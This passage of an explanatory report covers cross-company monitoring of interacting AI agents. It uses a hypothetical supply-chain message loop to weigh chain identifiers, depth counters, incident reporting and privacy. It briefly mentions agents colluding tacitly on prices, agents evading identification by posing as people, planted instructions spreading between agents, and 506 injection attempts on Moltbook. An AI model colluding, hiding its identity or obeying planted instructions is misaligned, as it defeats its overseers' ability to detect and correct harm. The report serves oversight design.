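$$0.5 \times 4 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

That corresponds to a branching ratio of about 1.05 per message, so this is runaway behavior. But if each agent normally receives between 800 and 1,200 messages a day, all four counts can still look normal after ten days, even though the loop has grown sixfold. The ratios look normal too, because every agent reacts to messages as it did before the carrier added the link. The distributor's ratio of 4 comes from the way it normally ships gloves.

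Any of the four could stop the growth. If the distributor's agent put all four shipments in one message and the manufacturer's agent answered with one booking, the product would fall to 0.3. But no company has a reason to change anything, because none can calculate the product from its own log.

Adding up the companies' message counts wouldn't help either. On the tenth day, the loop adds about 9 percent to the combined total of 4,000, which is less noticeable than the 12 percent it adds at the manufacturer alone.

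### What would join the records

The simplest remedy is an identifier passed along the chain. The hospital's software attaches a random number to each revised order, and the other companies' software copies it into every message that results. The hospital can then count 12 delivery changes received for every 5 revisions it sent, or 2.4 each. Its agent revises an order in response to half of these changes, so the hospital can calculate the growth factor of 1.2 without a shared database or any knowledge of what happened in between.

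A counter for reply depth is more informative than a returning identifier, which may just be telling the hospital that its delivery time has changed. Before the carrier added the link, no chain went past its fourth step, but the loop reaches step 20 on the fifth day.

Every company has to cooperate, though. If software copies the identifier correctly at 90 percent of steps, about 66 percent of messages still carry it after one lap, but only 12 percent do after five laps. An agent that answers ten messages with a single message also has to pass on all ten identifiers.

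Agent identifiers show who acted. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching one to an agent's requests, as web browsers attach headers to theirs. The identifier could name a particular agent or only reveal that an agent was involved. An "agent card" could also list the agent's goals, tools and test results, and the people responsible for it. In the glove loop, the hospital could use this information to find out whom to call, but not which message prompted which.

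Shared credentials undermine both kinds of identifier. According to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, people commonly share their own credentials with agents, and services may then struggle to tell the agent from the person. A counter of steps since the last human message would reset to zero each time it mistook an agent's message for a person's.

Companies also have to log the same events in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labeled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things at two companies. Differences in counting are just as harmful. If the distributor logged its four shipment messages as one event while the manufacturer logged one booking per message it received, the calculated product would be 0.3 instead of 1.2, and the loop would seem to be dying out.

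Incident reports could help companies recognize a pattern that another company has already found. Reid and colleagues note that the main public databases include only harms that have become public, so they miss many of the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties, sharing information publicly and providing a channel through which outsiders can report problems.

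Its definitions fit runaway behavior poorly. A "control incident" requires significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. In the glove loop, every agent follows its instructions and stays within its permissions, so the loop probably wouldn't qualify. Actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions also count as instructed, which would exclude some of the contagion described earlier.

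### What companies can use now

NIST began a broader effort on February 17, 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published that month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project that would include logging agents' actions and tracking where their data came from. They asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs but named no common format for them. The project would start with agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

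The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing". On October 27, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addressed design principles, so this work was still at an early stage.

| | In use | Early or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | OAuth 2.0, which grants software limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives software a cryptographic identity | Agent cards, and credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user |
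| Following a chain | Reply headers in email | Transaction Tokens, which carry permissions along a chain of calls |
| Common logs | The consolidated audit trail for US stocks | A shared format for agents |
| Incident reports | Public databases of known harms | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses |
| Pooled monitoring | A fraud-detection trial by 13 banks | Monitoring of agents across companies |

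Transaction Tokens come closest to a chain identifier, but they are meant to narrow an agent's permissions as it delegates work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework for delegation with clear chains of accountability. Both would help establish who authorized an action, but they aren't designed to count how many times a chain of requests loops back through the same agents.

Software for testing agents is further along. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, tags each message with data about its origin, so researchers can reconstruct chains of cause and effect afterward. Such tracing is much easier in a test, where one party controls every agent.

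### Risks derived from scenarios

Even with joined records, somebody has to know which circles to look for. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) tried to identify systemic risks in advance. They collected examples from earlier publications, then developed two scenarios, one about an electricity grid with AI agents and one about social welfare. From the grid scenario, they derived risks such as herding among trading agents and tacit collusion, in which agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement. From the welfare scenario, they derived the risk of implicit social scoring.

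The study uses an existing classification that sorts collective behavior by its feedback. A system with both reinforcing and restraining feedback tends to settle, while one with only one kind may become unstable. Darius and colleagues consider the unstable type a potential source of systemic risk. They also developed diagrams that distinguish direct messages from influence through a shared environment. If the carrier had drawn such a diagram before connecting its agent to the hospital's, it might have noticed the circle.

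Scenarios can show how a failure could happen, but not how often it does. Darius and colleagues did not measure incidents, so an operator can't use their study to work out which risk is most common or where to set an alarm.

Bisconti and colleagues regard a study by Hammond and colleagues (2025) as the closest earlier work. They say it identifies three ways for groups of agents to fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The type of failure affects whether companies have a reason to share their records. In the glove loop, which is miscoordination, all four companies waste effort and would gain from comparing records, but companies whose agents collude on prices profit from it and have a reason to withhold theirs. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that marketplaces look for synchronized price changes themselves and require companies to share monitoring data.

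### The dispute over shared monitoring

The best argument for shared monitoring is that some observers can't see a pattern that is obvious to others. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for agents on Moltbook. Sixty were duplicate posts from one account. Moltbook's operators could count all 60, but a company whose agent read two of them would have had little reason to suspect a campaign.

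The bank trial, which the payment network Swift ran in 2025, offers some precedent for cooperation, since banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But banks already agree that fraud is bad, while the companies in a supply chain may disagree about whose agent should change. Seeing all the traffic doesn't guarantee a response either. OpenAI had access to its own agents' message board in 2026 and still took about two months to understand what they were doing.

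Privacy is the most serious objection. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents is nearly the same as information about the person. A log of one personal agent might include medical appointments, purchases and letters to a lawyer. Agents may also be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies, and governments or those companies could abuse that access.

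Businesses have secrets to protect too. The hospital's glove orders could reveal how many patients it expects, and the distributor's ratio of 4 gives some information about its warehouses. Storing the messages would cost far less than changing the software at every company in a chain. A million messages a day at 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, or 0.1 gigabytes if a company keeps only 100 bytes per message for identifiers and times.

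Some agents won't carry identifiers. Services could refuse them, but Chan and colleagues note that an agent can avoid refusal by using a website as a person would. Refusal could also push users toward a few approved providers, even if those providers collected too much data. Free, independent certification, like the service Let's Encrypt provides for secure websites, could limit this. Missing identifiers matter less for accidental loops, which nobody is trying to hide, than for attacks.

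A thief who broke into a central database could also steal many companies' records at once, and an outage would leave all of those companies without shared monitoring. Passing identifiers along the chain avoids both problems because each company keeps its own log.

### Sharing less than everything

Chan and colleagues propose giving each party only as much access as it needs. A party might receive totals, records without names, or identifiable records, and might have to request specific records and justify the request. The kind of access a party has determines which indicators it can calculate.

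| Indicator | Daily totals only | Reports above a volume threshold | Chain identifiers and times, without content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in activity | Survives | Appears late | Survives |
| Requests per completed result | Survives if everyone counts results the same way | Survives only for heavy users | Survives if the records mark completion |
| Concentration of choices | Survives if the totals are separate for each supplier | Misses small buyers | Survives if the records name recipients |
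| Variance ratio of orders | Survives if the totals are quantities ordered | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Branching ratio | Survives only if companies share the right ratios | Lost | Survives |
| Reply depth | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Copied instructions | Lost | Lost | Lost |

If the four companies shared only the ratios 0.5, 4, 1 and 0.6, anyone who knew the route could multiply them and find the loop without reading any messages. But each ratio has to describe only this kind of message, because a distributor that averaged over all its customers could report a quite different number.

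Totals can also expose individual participants. If a town has only one hospital, the town's hospital total is that hospital's own count. Adding random noise, as Chan and colleagues suggest, protects small participants but can hide small loops. Noise of about 50 messages a day would conceal the hospital's 10 messages.

Financial regulators also use thresholds. Chan and colleagues cite the CFTC, which collects identifying information on traders above a set size so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. This works when large participants cause the harm. If companies had to report any agent that received more than 2,000 messages a day, the first report on the glove loop would come on day 22, when the loop was 55 times its original size.

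A threshold on depth works much better here. If companies reported only chains that passed step 20, the first report would come on day five, and ordinary orders would stay private. Companies would still have to pass a counter along, but they could keep the content to themselves.

Contagion is harder to detect without access to the content of messages. Companies could exchange fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a text, and look for matches. But an exact fingerprint changes completely when an agent rewords an instruction, and a code that reflected meaning would reveal more of what the message said.
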